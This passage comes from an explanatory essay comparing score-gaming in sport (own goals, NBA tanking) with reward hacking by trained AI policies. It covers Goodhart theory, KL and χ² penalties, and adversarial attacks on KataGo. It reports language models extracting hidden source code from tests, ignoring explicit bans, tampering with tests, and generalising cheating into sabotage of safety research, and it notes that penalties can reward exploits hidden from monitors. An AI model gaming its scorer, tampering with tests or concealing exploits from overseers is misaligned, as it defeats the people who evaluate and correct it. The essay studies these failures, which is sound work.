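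### How far a given amount of data goes

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that a developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

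√min(log M, K).

If the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Picking the best of N uses roughly log N nats, so with a limit of K nats the gain is at most about σ√(2K). The number of comparisons in the data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and can't be used to identify an answer better than the best of those.

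The lower limit applies, so the divergence budget should grow in line with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With a thousand times as much data, a developer can usefully allow about 7 more nats of divergence. But going from 1,000 comparisons to a million, which doubles log M, raises the best possible gain by only 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, but log M explained 99.0 per cent and did slightly better than √log M when the labels contained errors. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiment does rule out a gain proportional to the amount of data or to its square root.

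Each question came with 300 comparisons, so adding data meant adding questions. Spreading the comparisons differently might give another result. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the mathematical model, the ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, so extra optimisation brings no benefit but does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires proxies that score unfamiliar answers higher than the data justify.

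### What happens when there is no slack left

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. As a simplified example, suppose a basketball player can train for up to ten hours a week, with x hours spent on shooting and y on defending. Her selectors look mainly at her points, so the proxy is 2x + y. Defending does more to help her team win, so the true reward is x + 2y. She currently spends two hours on each.

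| | Shooting | Defending | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All ten hours in use | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While she has spare time, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of shooting for every hour of defending, which also raises the true reward. Once she is using all ten hours, she can raise the proxy further only by replacing defending with shooting, and the true reward falls from 14 to 10. The selectors use the same proxy throughout, so this fall is due to her running out of spare time.

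For a trained policy, Karwowski and colleagues replace the hours with the policy's *occupancy measure*, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, just as the player's proxy is a weighted sum of her hours. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides. Training moves the occupancy measure roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a side, then along that side. Moving along the side may lower the return under the true reward, even if the earlier movement raised it.

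Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small artificial environments, including grids and randomly generated decision problems. They drew the true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Almost all these proxies must have been hackable in Skalse's sense, so hacking was much less common than the theorem alone might suggest. But the figure includes even tiny falls, and nobody chooses real rewards at random, so it isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

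### A rule for stopping early

The same geometry shows when to stop. Treat each reward as an arrow pointing in the direction in which it increases fastest. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is at most θ. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow, it could be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true one. Once that exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward may be falling. The condition is equivalent to

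gain in proxy per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

The rule is to stop as soon as this holds. In the basketball example, the proxy's arrow has length √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 and the angle between the two arrows is about 37 degrees, which has a sine of 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 ≈ 1.34. On the first stretch, the proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, well above the threshold. On the second, it rises by 4 over a distance of 5.66, or 0.71 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the player should stop at six hours of shooting and four of defending.

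In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall, as the proof guarantees, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most would still be rising. For example, if the selectors' proxy had been exactly right, stopping would have lost the player 4 points out of 20.

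The designer needs a reliable upper limit for θ to use the rule, and setting one requires some knowledge of the true reward. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Calculating the occupancy measure also takes a lot of computation in large environments. The rule makes most sense where a bad outcome would be much worse than a mediocre one.

### When a KL penalty fails

Developers commonly use a KL penalty when they train language models on human preferences. The penalty is meant to keep a model's answers close to those that the reward model scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it works depends on how often the reward model makes very large mistakes.

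Suppose the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose this chance is 1/t³. A policy can then behave exactly like the starting policy except on rare occasions, when it gives an answer whose error pushes the score at least t above the starting average. If it does so with probability 10/t, the average score rises by at least 10, however large t is.

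| Error exceeds t | Chance under the starting policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 |

A policy can raise its average proxy score with an exploit that it rarely uses but that scores extremely highly. As the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, the policy diverges less from the original and the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, but the higher average score remains. The true reward hardly changes because the policy almost always does what it did before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

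This trick doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. This agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result about long tails.

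Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores of ordinary answers looked light-tailed. They also searched for text sequences with unusually high scores and found none worth exploiting. Producing the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point.

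This is reassuring about those two models, but both are small and old by the standards of 2026. An automatic test suite is a different kind of scorer. If it runs on a computer that the agent controls, one successful edit could turn a complete failure into full marks. The proof shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and ordinary training may never find one. The errors of real reward models are probably not independent of the true reward, so the favourable result for light-tailed errors isn't guaranteed to hold. Limiting the maximum score would rule out the catastrophe in the table, though a policy could still exploit smaller errors.

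### Penalties based on where a policy goes

Developers usually measure KL divergence between the actions that two policies choose, which can miss large differences in the results. A driver who takes one different turning makes almost the same choices as before but may end up in another town. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore base their penalty on the occupancy measure, which is how often each state and action occurs. They also replace KL with the *χ² divergence*, the average squared relative change in those frequencies.

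Squaring makes a big difference to rare, extreme exploits. As the exploit becomes more extreme, the KL penalty almost vanishes, while a penalty based on χ² grows. The square root of the χ² divergence rises from about 316 in the first row of the table above to about 32,000 in the last. Kwa and colleagues' criticism of KL divergence applies even when it compares occupancy measures, so switching from KL to χ² matters as well as switching to occupancy measures.

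Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these, instead of trusting one proxy and adding a penalty.

The true reward splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part that is unrelated to it. In the worst case, the unrelated part is lowest exactly where the new policy goes. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's, the improvement in true reward is at least

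rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Suppose r is 0.8 and P is 2. If χ² is 5, the guaranteed improvement is 1.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 standard deviation. If the policy has to move much further from the reference to get the same proxy reward, and χ² is 20, the formula gives 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, so the true reward might have fallen. The earlier penalty uses χ² without subtracting P², so it also penalises the part of the move that the proxy reward already accounts for.

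Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in five environments. Their method did better in the worst case, as expected, since they trained it for that. More impressively, it also earned a higher and less variable reward on average across a range of correlations.

The guarantee applies only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes visits. If the reference policy in CoastRunners had never entered the lagoon, for example, the correlation would not show whether points scored there tracked the true reward. The designer also has to estimate r without observing the true reward directly, and overestimating r makes the guarantee too optimistic.

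All these methods also assume that the scorer stays the same during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that when developers update both policies and scorers, the two can adapt to each other and may end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis, and none of the proofs above covers it.

### Which results apply to people

Skalse's theorem applies to anyone, not just a trained AI system, who wants a higher expected score and can vary their behaviour by degrees, such as a football team that attacks in some matches and defends in others. If the opponents' play is fixed and the points system ranks the team's strategies differently from the organisers' real aims, the team can change its strategy in some way that gains points but serves those aims less well. The team may not find such a change, and it may not be worth the effort.

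Kwa and colleagues also analyse selection in which everyone who scores above a threshold passes. They prove that if errors in the scores are independent of ability and have a much heavier tail, the average ability of those who pass approaches the average of all entrants as the threshold rises. A competition could come close to this if a few entrants could alter their own scores without limit. Raising the qualifying standard would then remove honest entrants faster than dishonest ones.

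The overoptimisation curves don't apply to sport in the same way. The values of α and β describe particular reward models and training methods, and nobody can calculate the KL divergence between an athlete's old and new styles of play. For the same reason, organisers can't use the KL and χ² penalties.

Early stopping applies only partly to people. A basketball player who has run out of practice time faces the same trade-off as a policy that has reached the edge of what is possible. But the stopping rule relies on a policy moving in small steps, with the true reward rising before it falls. Somebody who understands the rules can go straight to the behaviour that exploits them, as Barbados did with its own goal, without passing through an earlier stage at which an organiser could have stopped.

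## Where contestants and trained policies differ

### The case for one phenomenon

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that gaming by people and reward hacking by trained systems are the same phenomenon. They call it *proxy failure* and also find it in animals and in the brain.

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague paid a bounty for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead. Residents soon noticed live rats without tails, and some began to breed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

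In the theory, a *regulator* has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select *agents*. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the residents were the agents. The same terms cover peahens that choose peacocks by their tails, and a brain that uses dopamine as a rough signal of value. A drug that raises dopamine directly strengthens the habit of taking it, whatever its effect on the person's health. John and colleagues conclude that proxy failure doesn't require intentions, since the neural patterns that compete for reinforcement have none.

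"Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails" proposes two conditions for a pressure towards proxy failure. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways of raising it that are partly independent of the goal. Under a bounty on rat tails meant to reduce the number of rats, killing a rat and handing in its tail served both the goal and the proxy. Blocking up a rats' nest would have served only the goal, and breeding rats served only the proxy. If breeding is the easiest way to get tails, the bounty moves effort towards it.

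Pressure on a proxy need not lead to collapse. A peacock with too large a tail doesn't survive, and a firm that chases unprofitable internal targets eventually goes bankrupt. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to become more likely as systems become more complex, but admit that nobody has rigorously tested this. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* makes the bolder claim that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors.

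Optimizing a proxy as far as possible may still do no harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world whose true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. If happiness is the proxy, maximizing it raises x to about 4.25 and leaves y at zero. True value then falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both quantities started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2.

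Neth uses this example against an earlier argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that, under certain assumptions, maximising an incomplete proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Neth points out that the harm depends on how low that level is. In some cases, the proxy and true value don't conflict at all. If x + y can't exceed 5 and true value is x + 2y, maximising y alone also maximises true value.

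Contestants and policies often differ in how well they perform before a proxy is introduced. Footballers already play well and want to win before an organiser adds a bonus, so the bonus can make their play worse, as in the world that starts at 3 and 3. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so even a poor proxy may improve it for a while. Language models are more like the footballers, because they usually give reasonable answers before reinforcement learning begins.

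### Whose goal, and who misunderstood it

In a commentary published with the article, Tuomas Pernu asks who decides what counts as a failure. When somebody becomes addicted to a drug, the dopamine system is working as it should, and the addiction is a failure only from the point of view of the whole person. John and colleagues reply that proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agents one considers, and that no single choice is correct.

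That reply is reasonable, but it leaves out fairness to the contestants, which matters in sport. The own goal was a failure for the organisers but a success for Barbados, which had every right to want a place in the finals. Organisers who change a rule have to consider what is fair to the contestants as well as what they want themselves, whereas OpenAI didn't have to consider fairness to the policy steering the boat.

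Two other commentators, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, think the theory leaves out *intentional misunderstanding*. In their example, a parent tells a child who is watching videos on a tablet to put it down, and the child lays it on a table and keeps watching. The child knows what the parent meant and isn't maximising any score.

Ullman and Bridgers contrast children who exploit loopholes with engineers who write a faulty reward. The engineers often don't realise that they have asked for something other than what they want, because another person who read the reward would guess its purpose. Most learning algorithms don't infer that purpose. A list of exceptions won't stop a determined child, since each exception offers a new loophole. Telling the child "you know what I mean" may well work, but it has no effect on a machine that only maximises the reward it receives.

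John and colleagues weren't sure that intentional misunderstanding belongs in their theory. They preferred to keep proxies as single numbers, so that the mathematics of optimisation applies. This makes the theory more precise but leaves out one of the clearest differences between people and simple learning systems. The batter who protects his average knows that the selectors want wins, whereas the policy steering the boat had no information about what OpenAI wanted except the score.

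Another commentator, Moldoveanu, suggests that proxies fail because agents understand the task better than regulators do. John and colleagues agree that this is often true, but argue that proxies can fail without it. The CoastRunners example supports them, because the agent had no understanding of boats, races or designers and still found something its designers had missed.

The reply to the commentaries also distinguishes *open* proxy failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with, from *closed* proxy failure, where optimisation makes it worse. For example, three group matches are only a rough guide to which football team is best, even if everyone plays honestly, and more matches would make them a better guide. If teams are losing on purpose, more matches may only give them more opportunities to do so. An organiser who confuses the two kinds of failure may therefore choose a remedy that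 does harm.

### What a win is

In games, unlike most other uses of a score, the rules define what winning is. The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a well-known account of this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The easiest way for a golfer to get the ball into the hole would be to carry it there. The rules forbid that, and the golfer accepts them because without them there would be no game. On this view, Boris Onishchenko stopped fencing when he pressed the button in his sword, so he didn't win points at all, even by a forbidden method.

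Suits's account gives no such reason to reject a win by gaming, since the player has kept to the rules. In *Playing to Win*, David Sirlin, a game designer who also competed in fighting games, criticised players who refuse to use an effective move because it seems unfair, and who complain when others use it. He thought these players follow extra rules they have made up, and so lose to opponents who follow only the rules of the game. In his view, organisers can ban a tactic that ruins the game, but using it is legitimate until they do.

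This argument is more persuasive for a single match than for the rest of a competition. FIDE describes a chess rating as a measurement, and a measurement can be wrong even if every game behind it was legal. A qualifying place is also supposed to go to someone who deserves it. The rules don't always treat legal moves as proper play, either. The badminton pairs who served into the net on purpose broke a rule that required their best efforts, and cricket's laws appeal to the spirit of the game.

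A training reward is more like a rating than a match result. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the CoastRunners points for their own sake, so following the scoring is no defence of the policy. Suits's account is more persuasive when the reward is the result of a game, as it was for AlphaGo. One might expect no gap between such a program's reward and its target.

### Two attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves.

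The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player. During training it could also query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first attack used a scoring convention. In Go, each player tries to surround more of the board than the opponent, and the game ends when both players pass. Human players then usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't have saved them, and remove them before counting. KataGo had trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are meant for computers and count every stone still on the board.

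The adversary took one corner and left some stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed too early and the adversary passed in reply, which ended the game. The adversary scored points for its corner, which contained no KataGo stones. KataGo got nothing for its territory because the adversary's stones were still there.

This adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe.

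By Sirlin's standard KataGo had lost, though a Go player might object that it had really won. That objection is weaker than usual because KataGo had trained under the same rules. But the attack didn't show that KataGo was bad at the rest of Go, so the researchers blocked the attack by stopping KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. This barely affected its strength, since the modified program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used search.

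The researchers then trained another adversary, which found a different weakness: it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo made 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much it searches. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The adversary also won 72 per cent of its games against the original KataGo with ten million visits per move.

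Both adversaries beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but they lose to human amateurs, so they aren't strong players in any ordinary sense. Human experts can also learn the ring attack and use it against KataGo.

In the second attack, KataGo really does lose the ring, so a dispute about how to count dead stones can't explain the result. A better explanation is that self-play rewarded KataGo for beating itself, while its users wanted a program that could beat anyone. Winning against oneself is a proxy for playing well, but a player who never sets a particular trap may never learn to avoid it. So even a reward that follows the rules exactly can differ from the target.

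Neither program was reward hacking. KataGo lost, so it received no undeserved reward, and the adversary did what its designers wanted. The attacks are more like a football team discovering that a strong opponent can't defend corners, though KataGo's weakness was unusually large and lasted unusually long after people knew about it.

### What training reinforces

A player can work out that a tactic would help before anybody has tried it, whereas in simple reinforcement learning a policy has to take an action before training can strengthen it.

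Suppose a policy uses an exploit with probability p and plays honestly otherwise. Its expected reward is

p × (reward for the exploit) + (1 − p) × (reward for honest play).

In *policy-gradient* methods, training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. If a single parameter controls p through the usual S-shaped curve, the average change in that parameter is proportional to

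p(1 − p) × (reward for the exploit − reward for honest play).

When p is one half, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When p is one in 10,000, it is about 0.0001, so the average push towards the exploit is 2,500 times weaker. If p is zero, there is no push, however large the reward.

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued more generally that a system trained on reward will not necessarily want reward, though people often assume it will. In his account, reward is part of the training process and strengthens whatever the policy was doing, so the result depends on what that was. A policy will come to pursue reward itself only if training strengthens some way of thinking that aims at reward.

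A person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it because of what she cares about now. Similarly, a capable system might realise that it could set its own reward to the maximum, yet have no inclination to do so. On Turner's view, it would need a reason to do so based on what it already pursues.

KataGo's early passes fit this argument. KataGo was rewarded for winning, but passing early lost it the game. The network without search had apparently learned to pass when a position looked safely won, and it kept doing so in unfamiliar positions where passing was a mistake. A program that chose its moves in order to win, with a correct model of the rules, would have kept playing.

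Turner's argument is less convincing when KataGo uses search. KataGo then compares possible continuations and favours those that its network rates as likely to lead to a win. It is aiming at something very like its reward, although its estimate of the chance of winning can be badly wrong. The argument therefore fits a policy that plans towards a predicted score less well than one that acts directly on what it has learned.

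Another reply is that training may favour a policy that aims at reward. Suppose a system has to do thousands of tasks with different scorers. A collection of separate habits will work on some of them, while a system that works out what each scorer rewards may do well on nearly all. If training ever produces the second kind of system, its high scores will reinforce that strategy. Turner's argument shows that this isn't inevitable, but not that it is unlikely.

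For many purposes the disagreement doesn't matter. Skalse's theorem about hackable rewards compares only what policies do, and the boat would have circled whether or not it wanted points. The disagreement matters when conditions change. Suppose the targets in the lagoon stopped giving points. A system pursuing points would go elsewhere once it noticed, while one that had only learned to circle might continue. A system that wanted a high score for its own sake might also look for ways to change the score directly, so its developers would have reason to worry even if it had behaved well in training.

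### Models that reason about their scorer

The contrast between players and policies is weaker for language models, which can read instructions and write out a plan before acting. They are also trained on a great deal of human text, so they may have learned about an exploit without finding it by trial and error.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that capable models can reason about how people or programs will evaluate them. They arrange the kinds of reward hacking as an escalation: padding or flattery, then false reasoning, then manipulating a judge, and finally tampering with tests. The sequence is useful for sorting cases, but a model doesn't have to go through the stages in order.

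There is some evidence for this kind of reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code in METR's tests, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Either case is hard to explain as a habit like circling in a lagoon, because the system has to have some idea that a scorer exists and that information about it would be useful.

A model that tries to pass a test isn't necessarily seeking reward. It may look for the expected answer because the user asked it to pass, because similar behaviour earned reward in training, or because it now aims at high scores in general. All three causes would look alike in a single test. The model's written reasoning may help to tell them apart, but it isn't always a complete account of what caused the behaviour.

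MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks of the kind that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The tricks worked on the tasks in the study.

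The model learned to use the tricks. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, for example by cooperating with harmful requests and trying to sabotage AI safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. Another study, *School of Reward Hacks*, found a similar spread from cheating on harmless tasks.

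How far misbehaviour spread beyond the exploit depended on how the researchers described the cheating. When they told the model in its training instructions that using the exploit was acceptable, it still learned to use it, but the wider misbehaviour became much less common. The reward was the same in both versions, so the difference is hard to explain by rewards alone.

One plausible explanation is that training strengthened a general idea of what kind of system the model was. Cheating against instructions may have taught it that it was the kind that breaks rules, whereas using the exploit with permission was just part of the task. People make a similar distinction in poker, where lying about one's cards is part of the game, and we wouldn't expect a good bluffer to be a dishonest accountant. The analogy doesn't show that the model understood permission as a person would.

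Permission may also hide the problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment that appears in response to *contextual triggers*, which are features of a situation. The permission itself could become a trigger. If it appears in every training example, a model may learn to misbehave only when it sees similar words, and a test without those words would miss the problem. Researchers therefore have to test the model on prompts that resemble its training as well as on ordinary ones.

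Wang and colleagues also report that some of these behaviours can survive later safety training, so it is risky to treat an exploit as a harmless fault in one scorer. A basketball player who shoots at the wrong basket to get a rebound reveals something about his attitude to statistics, but organisers have much less reason to think that the shot itself will change how he behaves off the court.

### Attempts and opponents

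Training usually involves far more attempts than a sporting career. Suppose a policy has a one in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit on each attempt. The chance of finding it at least once is about 1 per cent in 100 attempts and 99.995 per cent in 100,000. Once the policy finds the exploit, training can make the policy use it more often. This helps explain how a process with no understanding can find an exploit that its designers missed.

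Contestants make up for some of the difference by learning from each other. Barbados needed only one attempt, and anybody who heard about the match could copy the idea. The teams in a sport can therefore search together for exploits over many seasons, even if each team tries only a few. A language model can also use people's discoveries if they appear in its training data.

Opponents also adapt, as Grenada did within seconds of the own goal. The KataGo adversary had an easier task because it trained against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) gave KataGo a chance to adapt.

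KataGo's developer had already begun training it on examples of the ring attack, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 92 per cent of games with a slightly different version of the attack. The extra training took only 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence.

They also found an unrelated weakness. In the *gift attack*, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one in return, but that capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the delay to save a group that had looked dead. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits per move. KataGo's training had included the rule against repetition, and its network received information about which moves the rule prohibited.

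The researchers next ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18 per cent of its games were against the adversary and the rest against itself. KataGo usually learned to beat the opponent it had just faced. But the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, and another that had never played the earlier versions won 81 per cent at 512 visits. This second adversary had used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defended program.

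Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because a program that always plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits gains little from exploring other kinds of position.

People easily understand the ring attack, and an expert can teach a beginner to stop it. People also see little difference in the later versions and find them no harder to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to handle them almost one at a time. So a policy may find exploits by making far more attempts than a person could, but learn less than a person does from each exploit used against it.

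Other trained systems may generalise better than KataGo, which plays only one game and can't read an explanation. A language model can read one, but it may not follow it when a shortcut scores better.

### Reputation and penalties

Contestants have reasons for restraint beyond the points at stake. Ricky Davis's own club fined him for shooting at the wrong basket, and Bob Sura apologised for a similar attempt. Players also have to deal with their teammates and opponents after the match. Many take up a sport because they enjoy it, so a win gained by gaming the score may mean little to them.

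In their reply, John and colleagues argue that organisers can weaken such motives by relying too heavily on proxies. Doctors who already want to help their patients may resent a target that implies they need a bribe to do so. Players might likewise resent a referee who treats them all as cheats. As far as anyone knows, a policy in training has no professional pride that a bonus could damage, but rewarding an exploit can weaken good behaviour it learned earlier.

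An ordinary policy also doesn't carry a reputation from one training episode to the next, so the boat had none to lose. A company that builds models does have a reputation, and Meta's suffered when its leaderboard entry turned out to differ from the model it had released. That risk may restrain a company, but it affects the model's behavior only if the company changes how it trains or uses the model.

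Penalties also affect contestants and trained policies differently. A sprinter may refuse a banned drug because she has read about the four-year ban, even if she has never failed a test. In simple reinforcement learning, a penalty has no effect until the policy breaks the rule and receives it. Reading about a penalty might influence a language model, but even an explicit ban didn't always stop o3.

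The arithmetic of the altered ski suits also shows how a penalty can train a policy to hide its exploits. Suppose honest play is worth 0, an undetected exploit is worth 1 and a detected one is worth −1. An obvious exploit that monitors catch 90 per cent of the time averages −0.8, while a hidden one that they catch 5 per cent of the time averages 0.9. Training will discourage the obvious exploit but strongly favour the hidden one if the policy ever finds it.

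The same arithmetic applies to an athlete choosing between two banned drugs, but some athletes would refuse both because they fear disgrace or think doping is wrong. The calculation leaves out those motives. If a policy has learned nothing that restrains it in a similar way, only the reward and the limits on what it can do will keep it from gaming the proxy score.

Contestants can also agree to change the competition. John and colleagues give the example of newborn marsupials, which race to reach their mother's teats. Strong forelimbs help a newborn win only if they are stronger than its rivals'. If every newborn had forelimbs half the size, the same ones would win and all would save energy. Marsupials can't make such an agreement, but athletes' organisations can support a ban on doping for much the same reason. Trained agents can learn to coordinate, as the pricing programs did, but they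 have no recognised way to ask for a better reward.

### Where the comparison holds

Comparing contestants with trained policies is most reliable for showing how a score relates to a goal, and least reliable where the comparison depends on motives, fairness or the effect of a threat. Language models fall between athletes and simple learning agents on several points, and the evidence about what they pursue is still weak.

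| Question | Contestants | Trained policies | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the score rise while the goal suffers? | Yes, as when a team loses to get an easier draw | Yes, as when the boat circles for points | Yes |
| Does this require an intention to exploit the score? | No, though many contestants have one | No | Yes for the outcome, no for blame |
| Does the score define success? | Yes for a match result, no for a rating | Only if the designer wants exactly what the reward measures | Only in part |
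| Does the competitor know what the organiser wants? | Usually | A simple agent doesn't; a language model often seems to | No for simple agents, undecided for language models |
| How does an exploit arise? | By planning, copying or accident | By reinforcement, and sometimes by planning | Only in part |
| Does the competitor want the score itself? | Sometimes, but people also want money, respect or enjoyment | It may depend on the system and its training | Undecided |
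| Does learning one exploit lead to wider misconduct? | The cases from sport don't settle this | It has happened in experiments with language models | Undecided |
| Do opponents limit the exploit? | Often, because people can adapt during a match | Less, if the scorer or opponent stays fixed | Only in part |
| Does reputation restrain it? | Often | Not directly in ordinary training | No |
| Do penalties reduce it? | Yes, and a threat may be enough | Yes, if training detects the exploit, but it may favour concealment | Only in part |

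## Changing the rules and correcting the reward

When organisers find that a rule rewards the wrong behaviour, they can change it, and contestants then look for the best response to the new rule. The NBA has repeated this cycle for more than forty years with its draft, which gives the weakest teams the earliest picks of new players, or the best chance of an early pick. Losing is most tempting for a team that can no longer reach the playoffs, the knockout stage that decides the championship.

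### Repairing the NBA draft

Since 1966, the league has awarded the first pick in six main ways:

| Drafts | Worst team's chance of the first pick | Gain in that chance from finishing last instead of second-last |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1984 | 50%, by a coin toss with the worst team in the other conference | 50 points if both teams are in the same conference, otherwise none |
| 1985–1989 | The same as every other team outside the playoffs, at first 1 in 7 | None |
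| 1990–1993 | 11 in 66, or 17% | 1.5 points |
| 1994–2018 | 25% | About 5 points |
| 2019–2026 | 14%, the same as the next two teams | None |
| From 2027 | 5.4%, the same as the next two teams | None |

*Losing to Win* (Taylor and Trogdon, 2002) compared three seasons under the first three systems, allowing for the quality of both teams and where they played. According to Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, teams out of the playoff race in 1983–84 were about two and a half times as likely to lose as teams heading for the playoffs. This presumably refers to the odds, since a team that normally loses half its games can't lose two and a half times as often. If so, an eliminated team would lose about 71 per cent of games that would otherwise be even.

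Taylor and Trogdon found no significant difference between eliminated teams and other teams in how likely they were to lose in 1984–85, when every team outside the playoffs had an equal chance in the lottery. In 1989–90, when the league had again weighted the lottery towards the worst teams, eliminated teams were more than twice as likely to lose as other teams.

The 1984–85 season makes the results from the other two seasons more convincing. Eliminated teams may also lose because their players are disappointed or because the coach is trying out young players, but those reasons existed in 1984–85 too. Still, only seven teams missed the playoffs that season, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

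Csató cites two later studies that support the general pattern. Price and colleagues (2010) confirmed it with more NBA data, and Fornwagner (2019) identified a deliberate strategy in ice hockey, where eliminated teams gave their better players less time on the ice.

The 2019 change also seemed to work at first. In 2017–18, the six worst NBA teams used lineups that were further and further from their best as the season went on. This pattern disappeared in 2018–19, even though the players in the next draft looked better, which should have made losing more tempting.

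The improvement didn't last. In 2025–26, with another strong group of players about to enter the draft, five teams won fewer than 18 per cent of their games after the mid-season All-Star break, more teams than in any earlier season, according to WCCB Charlotte's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). The league fined one of them, the Utah Jazz, $500,000 for keeping two of its best players out of the fourth quarter of two games, one of which Utah still won.

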